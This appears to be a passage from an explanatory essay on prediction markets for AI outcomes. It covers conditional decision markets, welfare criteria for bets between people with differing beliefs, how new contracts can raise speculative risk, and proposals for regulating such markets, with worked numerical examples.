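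Public odds could also influence officials by making a risk harder to ignore. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a forum post, suggests that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI companies, partly by revealing what employees know. It proposes subsidising the most important markets.

The post cites the replacement of Joe Biden in 2024 as a precedent, but it offers no evidence that the odds caused it, and the debate that moved the odds was public. The post also warns that people may behave differently if they know information will leak. An AI company that saw its plans reflected in market prices might tell fewer of its staff about a dangerous result.

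Timing is also a problem. An article in Asterisk found that a story usually has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. The writer has seen journalists quote odds on conflicts already in the news, but not a story that began with the odds. He therefore sees these markets as a way to monitor known risks, not to detect new ones. If AI works the same way, traders would arrive after a danger had made headlines, when officials would be under pressure anyway.

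### Markets that compare policies

In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise. Its contracts, traded in what are known as decision markets, depend on a condition. One contract might pay $1 if a serious AI incident happens in 2028, but only if Congress has passed a licensing law by then. If it hasn't, every trader gets their money back. A second contract covers the case where the law doesn't pass, and Congress would compare the two prices.

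This would also solve the regulator's problem with the 30-cent trigger. "Incident if the regulator intervenes" would trade at 10 cents and "incident if it doesn't" at 60. The regulator's decision wouldn't make either price wrong, because the exchange would cancel bets on the contract whose condition wasn't met. But if everyone expects the regulator to intervene, traders know they will probably get their money back on the second contract, so they have little reason to make sure that 60 cents is right.

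A more serious objection is that a conditional price doesn't measure what a policy causes, because whatever leads Congress to pass a licensing law may also affect the risk of an incident. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. Without a law, the risk of an incident is 50% if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is safe, and the law would halve the risk in both cases. Congress will learn more before it votes, and will pass the law with 80% probability if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is safe.

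If the law passes, there is an 89% chance that AI is dangerous, and the risk of an incident is about 23%. If the law fails, AI is probably safe, and the risk is about 17%. Market prices of 23% and 17% would both be correct, but someone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the law makes incidents more likely. If Congress instead decided by tossing a coin, the risk would be 15% with the law and 30% without it.

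One solution is to read the prices just before the vote, when traders may know as much as Congress does. If all the traders knew by then that AI was dangerous, the prices would be 25 cents with the law and 50 cents without it, and the difference would be the law's true effect. This fails if officials have secret information, as they might after a classified briefing. Another solution is to let a lottery make the decision occasionally and cancel all the bets when it doesn't. Traders would then have to forecast only the law's effect. But if the lottery decides one time in 20, traders get their money back the other 19 times, so a given piece of research earns them a twentieth as much. A legislature would not pass laws by lottery, but a regulator could use one to choose which AI developers to audit first.

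Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions about what will happen if a policy goes ahead. The people and institutions they were meant for have not adopted them, and forecasters face serious technical obstacles in answering them.

### Who uses the odds

In 2007 a group of scholars that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman said that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal markets. According to Asterisk, all of these trials were small and only some succeeded.

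Covid gave public markets a better opportunity to influence officials than AI has so far. Kalshi opened in July 2021 and offered weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, a contract on German cases exceeding 35,000 cost 3 cents, and it paid out. The markets had official data, quick results and readers with an obvious need for forecasts, but they drew only about $8,000 each on average, and no hospital system or disease agency appears to have adopted the forecasts, according to Asterisk.

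Low trading volumes aren't the only obstacle to influencing decisions. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but a former employee writing in Asterisk says they have had minimal institutional impact. He cancelled a trip in February 2020 because of its early Covid forecasts. He could act on a probability alone, but officials have to justify their decisions to other people, so they usually need reasons as well.

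Published arguments for using market odds on AI are still proposals. Neither Empiricrafting's case for sponsored markets nor the forum post on transparency names an official or company that has acted on AI odds. Empiricrafting does identify decisions that better markets could inform. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists supported job retraining more than any other policy response to AI. To retrain people, a government needs to know which occupations will still be hiring when they finish. To extend unemployment benefits, it needs to know whether displaced workers are between jobs or their occupations are disappearing, and how quickly they are likely to find work, which differs greatly between industries.

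## Is anyone better off when people bet on different forecasts?

People trade AI contracts voluntarily, and both sides of each trade expect to gain. Economists usually consider this enough to call a trade good. Their standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, each judging by their own beliefs. A bet between two people who disagree can meet this standard even when it is certain to leave the pair worse off.

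### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier and colleagues retell a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about a pillow's filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Wilson put the chance at 10%. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, so the winner would have to replace it for $50.

Stiglitz expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100, or $35. Wilson also expected to gain $35, because his calculation was the same with the outcomes reversed. But the $100 only moved from one man to the other, and they had to replace the pillow whatever was in it, so together they were certain to lose $50.

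Both consent because each expects the other to bear the loss. By Stiglitz's estimate, he gains $35 and Wilson loses $85. By Wilson's estimate, it is the other way round. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare this to an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on somebody else, though they disclose that one of the three of them doubts the word fits. The unusual feature is that the person who bears the cost agrees to it, because he thinks he is the one who will win. (The no-trade theorem rules out such bets only between rational people who start from the same probabilities.)

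### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement, in which people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, spurious unanimity. The article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin accepts that each person may have a defensible reason, but he argues that an observer judging what is best for the group needs to know people's reasons as well as their preferences.

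Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) compare two mathematically identical trades in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* to show why the reasons for trading matter. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple. In the other, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year and Bill thinks the chance is one-third, so they bet their dollars on it.

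An apple plays the same role in the equations as a dollar that Ann receives only if oil is expensive. But Alice and Bob can both be right about which fruit they like, and both get the fruit they prefer. Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and at the end of the year one of them has nothing.

### Two ways to repair the standard

Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of the participants' beliefs as reasonable. In the pillow example, these are all the probabilities from 10% to 90% that the filling is natural. They then judge everyone's welfare using one of these beliefs at a time. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one belief to the next.

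If Stiglitz has a 90% chance of being right, Wilson could give him $80 and leave the pillow intact. Stiglitz would get $80 instead of an expected $35, and Wilson would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. At 50%, each man expects to lose $25 on the bet, so both would do better not to bet. A better alternative also exists at every probability in between, so the bet is inefficient, and we can conclude this without knowing who is right about the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a simpler test, in which an observer adds up everyone's expected utility (a measure of how much they value their money) and checks whether betting lowers the total under every reasonable belief.

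Gilboa and colleagues add a condition to the ordinary Pareto standard. One outcome "no-betting Pareto dominates" another if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs, and if some single belief would make them all prefer it if they shared it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The pillow bet fails the second condition, because Stiglitz gains only if the chance of a natural filling is above two-thirds and Wilson gains only if it is below one-third.

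The condition allows many trades between people who disagree. In one of their examples, Agnes needs $1 million for a start-up that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90%, but isn't willing to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% and pays the $1 million for half the profit. He will gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above about 18%. Agnes can only gain. The deal is therefore worthwhile for both of them whether the chance is 90% or 30%.

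The two criteria differ on the pillow bet. By Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion, not betting is better than betting. By Gilboa and colleagues' criterion, the bet is not an improvement, but calling it off is not an improvement either, because both men would object.

The criteria also differ over which beliefs count. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have two units of income and can invest them in a joint project. The project pays her three and him nothing in state 1, him three and her nothing in state 2, and each of them four in state 3. She is certain of state 1 and he is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If both thought the three states equally likely, each would expect 2⅓ units, so the project passes the no-betting test. But every weighted average of their actual beliefs assigns state 3 zero probability, and in the other two states the project reduces their combined income from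 four units to three.

Gilboa and colleagues defend counting state 3 by arguing that if two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and perhaps both are. They admit that someone could then make a project pass by adding a state that neither person believes in, in which the project brings everyone eternal bliss. This is awkward for AI, because it is easy to describe a future in which a particular investment makes everybody rich. Adding a state can't make a pure bet pass, though, because one side's gain is the other side's loss in every state.

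### A bet on an AI milestone

A bet can leave people worse off even if nothing is destroyed. Suppose two people have $100 each and count every doubling of their money as an equal gain (log utility). One thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will reach a certain milestone this year, and the other thinks the chance is 30%. At a price of 50 cents, the optimist does best by buying 80 Yes contracts for $40, and the sceptic by buying 80 No contracts for $40. One ends the year with $140 and the other with $60.

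The optimist's expected gain in utility is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6), or 0.082, which is as good as a guaranteed 8.6% increase in wealth. The sceptic expects the same gain. The table shows how each would fare if the same belief were used to assess both.

| Belief applied to both | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | as if 8.6% richer | as if 22.6% poorer |
| 50% | as if 8.3% poorer | as if 8.3% poorer |
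| 30% | as if 22.6% poorer | as if 8.6% richer |

In every row, the sum of their utilities changes by ln(1.4) + ln(0.6), or −0.174, the same as if each of them had lost 8.3% of their money for certain. The belief doesn't affect this sum, because one of them always ends up with $140 and the other with $60. They still have $200 between them, but losing $40 lowers utility more than winning $40 raises it.

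This conclusion doesn't depend on adding up two people's utilities, which is controversial. At a 70% probability, the optimist's gamble is worth as much as a certain $108.58 and the sceptic's is worth $77.36, a total of about $186. Both would be better off with a certain $115 and $85 respectively. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove the same result for anyone who values each extra dollar less than the last, and for every probability except 0% and 100%.

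The loss depends heavily on how far apart the two people's forecasts are. If the forecasts are 55% and 45%, each person loses the equivalent of 0.5% of their wealth. If they are 90% and 10%, each person bets $80 and loses the equivalent of 40%.

Neither criterion rules out the contract itself. The translator with $300 buys 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents to insure against losing $100 of income to an AI product. With log utility, the translator gains from this trade if the probability that the product appears is above 55%. A seller rich enough not to mind the risk gains if it is below 60%. If both believe the same probability between 55% and 60%, they both want the trade, so it passes the no-betting test.

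Bryan Caplan's end-of-the-world bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky can also pass this test, because it is mostly a loan. Both men would want the deal if they agreed that the chance of doom was 40%, assuming that both discount money by 2% a year and that Caplan was going to save the $100 anyway.

### Overinvestment

In the previous section's example, speculation between enthusiasts and sceptics before a benchmark result lets an AI company sell a new share for $65, so it spends $60 on an expansion worth only $50 in the long run.

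This is belief-neutral inefficient. Both groups currently put the company's chance of success at 50%, so the loss is $10 under every weighted average of their beliefs. The existing owners gain $5, and the people who buy the new share lose $15 as a group, though each buyer expects to pass the loss on.

The waste may be small even if the price is far too high. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, each extra unit of capacity lowers the return on all the others. The best capacity is R/2, where R measures how profitable the business is. The company instead builds (R + δ/2)/2, where δ is how far enthusiasts move their estimate after news. If R is 2 and δ is 0.4, the company builds 10% too much, but its long-run value is only 1% below the maximum. Under the model's assumptions, the loss cannot exceed about 6%. Nobody has shown that spending on AI data centres fits those assumptions.

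Gilboa and colleagues' test gives a different answer. Suppose the new share sells for $64, so that its buyers also expect a small gain. If everyone believed that the company had a 90% chance of success whatever the benchmark showed, the owners, the first buyers and the people they resold to would all want to go ahead, so the expansion passes. The two criteria differ in whether they allow for investors' shared estimate of 50% being wrong. Top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten, so assuming that a shared estimate about AI is right would be unwise. But any project can pass this test if people are optimistic enough, so it gives little protection against a bubble.

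High prices can also pay for good projects. Suppose a company could spend $4.9 million on a project that returns $9.5 million, but can raise the money only by selling an older asset that will pay either $10 million or nothing. Only the company knows the probability that the asset will pay, and buyers consider every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Buyers worry that the company wants to sell because the asset is bad, so they will pay only $4.6 million, and the project doesn't happen.

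Now suppose that some buyers are sure the payoff will be $11 million if the asset succeeds, and others are sure it will be $9 million. The optimists will pay $5.5 million, so the company always sells and always builds. The optimists may have overpaid, but that only transfers money to the company, and everyone agrees that the project gains $4.6 million. Brunnermeier and colleagues, who adapt this example from the economist Jean Tirole, find that the outcome is efficient under every reasonable belief.

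### When settling the argument is useful

Sometimes cutting the pillow open is worthwhile. In another version of the story, Wilson thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous, and Stiglitz thinks the chance is 10%. Removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. If the pillow is harmless, they have wasted $50.

Opening the pillow costs society $35 on average by Stiglitz's estimate and gains it $85 by Wilson's. Society breaks even if the chance of poison is one in three, which lies between their beliefs, so the belief-neutral criterion gives no answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone in such cases. If the $100 benefit goes to Wilson, the no-betting test doesn't endorse the bet either, because Stiglitz gains only if the chance of poison is below one in three and Wilson only if it is above.

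Bets about dangerous AI capabilities could easily be like this. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could help someone make a weapon, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 1%. They bet on the result of a test that costs $50,000, and discovering the danger would prevent $1 million of harm. The test is worth $150,000 more than it costs if the researcher is right, and $40,000 less if the sceptic is right. So nobody can judge whether the bet is a good idea without taking a view on how likely the danger is.

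### Can both sides be reasonable?

One objection is that two sensible people can start from different probabilities without either making a mistake. Brunnermeier and colleagues largely avoid this objection by assuming the planner is sure that somebody's belief is distorted, for example by overconfidence, and by setting aside people who simply started from different views. Their criterion is therefore less reliable for judging bets between careful forecasters than bets between gamblers.

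Gilboa and colleagues don't assume that anyone has made a reasoning error, but they accept that their criterion is useless under two views of probability. If scientists could measure the probability of an event, people would agree on it and have nothing to bet about. If probabilities were only a way of describing people's choices, a bet on oil would be no different from a swap of fruit. Gilboa and colleagues think most economic forecasts lie between these extremes, because people give reasons for their probabilities and change them when they see new evidence, whereas nobody tries to argue Alice out of liking apples.

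Forecasts about AI fit that description. Matthew Barnett, for example, brought forward his forecast for AI that transforms human life after losing his bet on benchmarks. But two people could share all their evidence and still disagree about something that will happen only once, and it may be impossible to show that either is wrong. The loss in the 70/30 example would remain, because it is the same in both outcomes. Someone can reject that conclusion only by holding that how well each person expects to do matters, rather than how well the two will do together. Evidence about AI won't settle that moral disagreement.

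Many people don't have a single probability for AI milestones. Someone who thinks the chance is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and who judges each choice by its worst case, would refuse both sides of the bet at 50 cents. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that such people may have good reasons to make trades that no single shared probability would justify, so they extend the test to allow trades that a shared range of probabilities can justify.

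### Fun, freedom and other people's money

Betting can also be fun. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that enjoyment could have justified cutting up the pillow to settle the bet, and suggest that a planner could simply ask the two men why they were betting. Most private bets on AI wouldn't have to be very enjoyable to justify the risk. If two people with $100,000 each and log utility bet $100 at even odds, the risk costs each of them the equivalent of five cents. The time they spend on the bet may be worth more than that. Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test requires 24 hours of interviews for each trial, although many people would be interested in the result.

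Paternalism is a more serious objection, since both people in the 70/30 example would be annoyed if somebody stopped them. Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic but call it "collective paternalism". It applies to losses that come from disagreements within a group, never to one person's choice, such as putting all their savings into one AI company. These losses don't always involve trade. If all drivers agree on the accident rate but each expects the accidents to happen to somebody else, the criterion can favour a seat-belt law.

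Brunnermeier and colleagues also want evidence that beliefs are distorted. For example, research has found that people invest heavily in their own employer or in similar companies, and tend to lose money on these investments. Hedging would lead them to buy other assets and inside knowledge would make them money, so a planner could conclude that mistaken beliefs were the likely reason.

Gilboa and colleagues' criterion gives less support for a ban. Under it, a bet can't be defended on the grounds that it makes both sides better off, but that doesn't mean they would be better off if somebody stopped them. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restrictions is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. Suppose one pension fund bought Yes contracts on AGI and another bought No. A worker with savings in both would be paying two sets of managers to bet against each other.

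They suggest that a regulator could require the parties to a large deal to present one belief under which none of them loses. The regulator wouldn't need to know what they really believed, but it would have to decide how much risk each kind of institution should accept. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, find that two deals can each pass this test but together amount to a bet that fails it. They prove that this can't happen if the parties start with no risk and every deal only moves existing money between them.

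Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, under which each person must believe that the trade is good for everyone else involved. Suppose Ada must work 16 hours a day for three years on her start-up, which she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Her investor thinks the chance is 30%, which is enough for him to make money but not enough to make the work worthwhile for her. Their deal passes the no-betting test but fails the stricter one, because the investor believes it is bad for Ada. Many employees who accept low pay and shares in an AI start-up may be in Ada's position.

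### Do bets pay for better information?

Bets also reward people for finding things out. Brunnermeier and colleagues examine this in a model of two people with log utility. Half the time, each gets a steady income of $10. The other half, an event decides which of them gets $5 and which gets $15. One person can pay to learn whether their incomes are steady, and the other can work it out from that person's trades. The knowledge helps both, because it lets them insure each other by exactly the right amount.

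If they agree about the event, the buyer gets only half the benefit and may not pay. If they disagree, the buyer also wants the information to bet more effectively, and will pay more for it. But the information then leads to larger bets, so it is worth less to the pair. The model gives roughly these values, as percentages of one person's income.

| Chance each gives the event | Value to the buyer | Value to the pair |
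|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% and 40% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 70% and 30% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 80% and 20% | 4.7% | 1.3% |

If the information costs 3.5%, two people who agree won't buy it, although they should. If one forecasts 70% and the other 30%, the buyer pays for it and the pair benefits. At 80% and 20%, the buyer still pays, but the information is worth less than it costs. So moderate disagreement can lead people to buy information that is worth its cost, but severe disagreement, which is common about AI, can lead them to overpay.

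In that model, the information is valuable because the two people use it to insure each other. A market price for an AI milestone could be worth more than the traders lose if governments or companies used it to make better decisions, but there is little evidence so far that they do. A sponsor can also pay for accurate forecasts without asking anyone to risk their savings, as Metaculus does with its prize tournaments.

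## Do more markets raise welfare when people disagree?

People can use a new AI contract to insure against AI or to gamble on it. Economists have usually counted a new market as a gain, because anyone who doesn't like it can stay out. That argument is weaker when people disagree about AI, since many of them will use the contract to take on risk instead of reducing it.

### What complete markets achieve

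In a complete market, people can buy and sell a claim on every relevant future outcome. Economists have proved that trade in such a market leads to an efficient result, in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a claim pays a dollar only if an AI milestone is reached. If one person values it at 60 cents and another at 40, both gain when the second sells it to the first for 50. In a complete market, people keep trading until no such differences remain. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, call the efficiency of complete markets the conventional wisdom of their profession, and note that people rely on it when they argue against regulating financial markets.

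The proof assumes that no trader can set prices, that trades can't harm outsiders, and that every relevant claim exists. It also judges each person's gain by that person's own beliefs, the same standard by which the pillow bet counts as an improvement.

AI markets are far from complete, because the exchanges list few contracts on jobs or safety. Hart (1975) showed that adding a market while others are still missing can leave everyone worse off, even when they all agree on the probabilities. Simsek (2012), in *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, attributes the harm to changes in prices. For example, rents in a town might fall whenever AI puts its translators out of work, which partly makes up for their lost income. If other residents buy a contract that pays out when that happens, they will have more to spend on housing, and rents may stay high. Such price changes can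 outweigh the benefits of a new contract for everybody. Today's AI contracts are much too small to move rents, so this would matter only if the markets grew enormously.

### One contract, used as insurance and as a bet

Suppose a worker will earn $60 this year if an AI milestone arrives and $100 if it doesn't, while the owner of an AI business will earn $140 if it arrives and $100 if it doesn't. Together they earn $200 either way, so a contract could remove all the risk for both. If both have log utility and think the milestone is 50% likely, a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the milestone arrives, trades at 50 cents. The worker buys 40 from the owner for $20 and ends with $80 whatever happens, and the owner ends with $120.

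Now suppose the worker thinks the chance is 30% and the owner thinks it is 70%. At a price of q dollars, the worker's income is worth 100 − 40q and the owner's is worth 100 + 40q. With log utility, each wants to spend a share of that value equal to their own probability on money that arrives with the milestone. There are $200 of such money, at q dollars each, so

0.3 × (100 − 40q) + 0.7 × (100 + 40q) = 200q

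which gives a price of about 54 cents. The worker buys 37 No contracts for $16.80, and ends with about $43 if the milestone arrives and $120 if it doesn't. Without the contract, the worker had $40 at risk. With it, the worker has $77 at risk.

The worker's trade combines a hedge and a bet. To hedge alone, the worker would buy 40 Yes contracts. Disagreement with the owner makes the worker want to sell 77, for a net sale of 37. If their probabilities were 40% and 60%, the hedge and the bet would almost cancel out, and the worker and owner would barely trade.

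| Chance of the milestone, according to worker and owner | Worker's income (milestone / none) | Owner's income (milestone / none) | Certain income worth as much to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract available | $60 / $100 | $140 / $100 | $196 |
| 50% and 50% | $80 / $80 | $120 / $120 | $200 |
| 40% and 60% | $61 / $99 | $139 / $101 | $196 |
| 30% and 70% | $43 / $120 | $157 / $80 | $184 |

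The last column assumes that the true chance is 50%, but the contract in the bottom row does harm whatever the chance is. With log utility, the sum of the two people's utilities rises and falls with the product of their incomes. The trade lowers that product from 8,400 to about 6,770 if the milestone arrives, and from 10,000 to 9,600 if it doesn't. Yet by their own estimates, the contract is as good as a 2.9% raise for the worker and a 1.2% raise for the owner.

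The problem remains if the worker is more worried. If the worker thinks the milestone has a 70% chance of arriving and the owner thinks it has a 30% chance, the worker buys far more Yes contracts than the hedge requires, and ends with $123 if the milestone arrives and $46 if it doesn't.

### Why new contracts encourage larger bets

Simsek (2013), in the published version of his paper, shows how general this is. When traders can use one contract, each trader's position is

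−c / σ² + m / (θ × σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the contract's payoff. The first term is the hedge. It depends on c, which measures how closely the trader's income follows the payoff, compared with other traders' incomes. The second is the bet. It depends on m, how much more the trader expects the contract to pay than the others do, and on θ, the trader's dislike of risk.

Simsek measures risk by the average variance of traders' final wealth. He splits this into "uninsurable variance", which would remain if everyone agreed, and "speculative variance", which their bets add. A new contract can never raise the uninsurable part, because traders who share risks as well as possible can ignore it, and it can never lower the speculative part, because it gives people more ways to bet. In his model, the expected profit on a trader's best bet is twice what the trader would pay to avoid its risk,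 so traders always take more risk when they see more profitable bets. He assumes that traders agree on how uncertain a payoff is and disagree only about its average. That doesn't quite fit a Yes/No contract, but the worker and the owner show the same pattern.

His own example has two traders whose incomes move in opposite directions. To put it in AI terms, suppose the incomes depend on AI progress and, with a weight of α, on the wider economy. The traders agree about the economy. One expects AI progress to be ε above the midpoint of their forecasts, and the other expects it to be ε below. If an exchange lists a contract that tracks their incomes, risk rises when

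ε > θ × (1 + α²)

So the disagreement has to be larger than the dislike of risk multiplied by the size of the risk to be shared. The table gives the variance of each trader's wealth when θ and α are both 1.

| Contracts available | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Incomes | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Incomes and the economy | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The bottom row is surprising because the traders agree about the economy. They use the economy contract to hedge the part of the income contract that they don't want to bet on. Their bet on AI progress then carries less unwanted risk, so they make it larger. Simsek calls this the hedge-more/bet-more effect. A regulator therefore can't assume that a contract is harmless because nobody disagrees about it.

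Cheaper trading also leads to larger positions. Simsek's *Financial Innovation and Portfolio Risks* finds that lower trading costs reduce risk when disagreement is small and increase it when disagreement is large. Exchanges that cut fees or pay interest on AI contracts may therefore help hedgers in one market and make gamblers worse off in another.

Exchanges may also prefer the contracts that do more harm. Suppose an exchange can list either the income contract or one on AI progress alone, and earns a fixed share of what traders think they gain. When ε is 1.5, traders value the progress contract twice as highly, so the exchange lists it. This raises the variance from 2 to 3.25, whereas the income contract would have cut it to about 1.1. The result is consistent with exchanges listing contracts on leaderboards and launch dates instead of translators' earnings, though leaderboard and launch-date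 contracts are also easier to settle.

How much people must disagree before new markets raise risk depends on how much risk they have to insure. Simsek tests the theory on a proposal for assets tied to the national incomes of the G7 countries. If everyone agreed, two such assets would cut the standard deviation of Americans' yearly consumption from $364 to about $315, in 1985 dollars. But the assets would raise average risk if the standard deviation of people's income forecasts were only 2% of that of income itself, or about $7 on an average income of $14,784. Professional forecasts of US growth differ about 12 times as much, although some of the variation among them probably comes from private information.

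People disagree far more about AI than about next year's national income, but some also have far more to insure. National incomes seldom change by more than a few per cent, whereas a translator could lose most of their income to AI. The worker and the owner had to disagree by about 20 points before the contract stopped reducing their risk. AI contracts might therefore be useful to people with a lot to lose, even though forecasts differ so much.

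### The case for incomplete markets

Blume and colleagues prove a stronger result. If two people disagree, trading in complete markets can't produce an efficient outcome under any single true probability. The worker and the owner always have $200 between them, so whatever the true chance of the milestone, efficient sharing would give each of them the same income whether or not it is reached. Instead, each ends up with more in the outcome they thought more likely.

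This doesn't identify a better arrangement. Suppose two people with log utility put the chance of an event at 60% and 40%, and trade until each would hold 60% of their combined money if the outcome they think more likely happens. Both would be better off with an even split if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one of them is better off with the bet.

Blume and colleagues compare market designs by simulation. Two people share a fixed total income each year, one receiving a third and the other two-thirds, with even odds of who gets which. One person knows the odds, and the other thinks he has a 55% chance of getting the smaller share. With complete markets, the mistaken person's consumption falls on average from 49% of the total to 43% over 100 years, but he thinks he has been unlucky and expects to recover. Compared with a world where both know the odds, he loses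 the equivalent of 6.45% of his consumption every year.

If the two can only save and borrow, the mistaken person does better. He saves because he expects bad years, and his share of consumption rises to 53% on average. He is still slightly worse off than if he had known the odds, because he postpones too much spending.

The simulations then let each person's estimate be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and score each design by the worse-off person's welfare under the worst combination of beliefs. The table gives each design's improvement over complete markets as a permanent rise in consumption.

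| Market design | True chance is 50% | True chance is anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving and borrowing only | 6.4% | 22.1% |
| All claims, with debts limited to two years' income | 2.7% | 20.0% |
| All claims, with a tax on trades | 2.9% | 13.9% |

These figures are large partly because they describe worst cases. When the true chance is 50%, neither complete markets nor a system with only saving and borrowing is clearly better for more than half of the possible pairs of beliefs, because one person gains and the other loses. If everyone's estimates are within one percentage point of the truth, complete markets are better.

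The simulation may also understate the value of insurance, relative to savings, against the risks from AI. Its good and bad years come at random, so someone who saves in good years can get through bad ones. A translator whose occupation disappears may not have another good year, and would need a contract that pays out when the occupation disappears. Blume and colleagues' best limit on debts, 36% of a year's income, still leaves room for insurance because it is just above the 33% that people would borrow if they were only hedging.

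### Do bad forecasters run out of money?

The mistaken person's decline is an example of a general result. Blume and Easley (2006) proved that if markets are complete and everyone is equally patient, traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose almost everything to traders with more accurate ones.

Suppose two traders with log utility start with equal wealth. One is overconfident and gives each of the year's 12 monthly contracts a 70% chance, while the other is accurate and gives each one 50%. Six of the contracts pay out. Each Yes multiplies the ratio of the overconfident trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.7/0.5, and each No multiplies it by 0.3/0.5. The ratio ends the year at 0.35, so the overconfident trader has 26% of their combined money. If that trader had given each contract 55% instead of 70%, the share would still be over 48%.

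The shift of money towards good forecasters makes prices more accurate, but it can ruin the people who were wrong. The shift is also slow when contracts settle rarely, as those on AGI do.

Real markets don't meet the conditions for the theorem. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, study markets where some traders can trade only some of the assets, and find that prices and the division of wealth differ from those in a complete market. Access to AI investments and bets is restricted in this way, since many pension funds can't buy event contracts and many ordinary investors can't buy shares in private AI companies. New gamblers also keep arriving with new money, so inaccurate traders as a group may never disappear.

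### What everyone else gains

Simsek leaves out the information that speculators add to prices, and warns that including it could change the conclusion about welfare. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that some people want to subsidize gathering information because it is a public good, while others want to tax trading to discourage speculation.

A rough calculation shows how useful such information would have to be to make up for the harm from trading. If the worker's and owner's incomes are multiplied by 1,000, they have $200,000 between them. With forecasts of 30% and 70%, trading leaves the pair about $12,000 worse off than having no contract, so a thousand such pairs would be about $12 million worse off. A government that spends $1 billion on retraining would make up for this if the contract's price made the programme 1.2% more effective.

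With 100,000 pairs betting, the losses would be 100 times larger. The price would be more useful to the government only if the extra trades made it more accurate, and Asterisk found no clear sign of that in shorter markets. For gathering information, a small sponsored market or a forecasting tournament with prizes is therefore better value than large-scale public betting.

### Duffie's objections

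Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, doubts that governments should act against speculation that harms nobody else. He sees little reason to stop two investors who know they disagree and still want to trade. A regulator would also have to stop people from betting against a market they think is in a bubble, and they may be right. In AI, this could mean blocking trades by sceptics that might have brought prices down. He is more open to restrictions for people with a gambling addiction.

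Duffie also argues that beliefs and tastes are hard to separate. A worker who thinks the milestone is 50% likely, but values money 2⅓ times as much if it doesn't arrive, would make exactly the same trades as the one who thinks the chance is 30%. Such a preference could be reasonable if AI made most goods very cheap, because a dollar would then matter less after the milestone. The worker who ends with $43 or $120 might therefore not be making a mistake.

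This objection is stronger for bets on AI than for most others, because people don't know what money would be worth after a drastic change. It is weaker for a contract on next month's leaderboard, which will hardly affect anyone's cost of living. It also doesn't rebut Gilboa and colleagues' point that people can argue about forecasts in a way they can't about tastes.

His last objection is that regulators would struggle in practice to tell speculation from hedging. Someone who buys No on a milestone may be gambling, or may own part of an AI start-up that will fail if the milestone is missed. Traders who quote prices for others also take risks in the hope of profit, so a ban on speculation could catch the people who make hedging possible. Exchanges match strangers' orders automatically, so nobody knows why the other side is trading. Regulators who tried to find out could slow trading so much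 that hedging became harder, according to a summary of his argument by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015).

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* proves that only a regulator who allows every trade meets three conditions. The regulator shouldn't object to a trade between people with identical beliefs, shouldn't object to a combination of unrelated trades of that kind, and should accept each of two unrelated trades alone if it accepts them together. A supporter of regulation could reject the second condition, since Gayer and colleagues have shown that two deals that each pass the no-betting test can together amount to a bet.

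### Approving contracts before people can trade them

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) proposes an agency that would approve new financial products before anyone could sell them, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. A product would pass if people were likely to use it more often for hedging than for speculation. In the published version, if the result of this test was unclear, the agency could consider other effects, such as whether the product helps direct capital to good uses.

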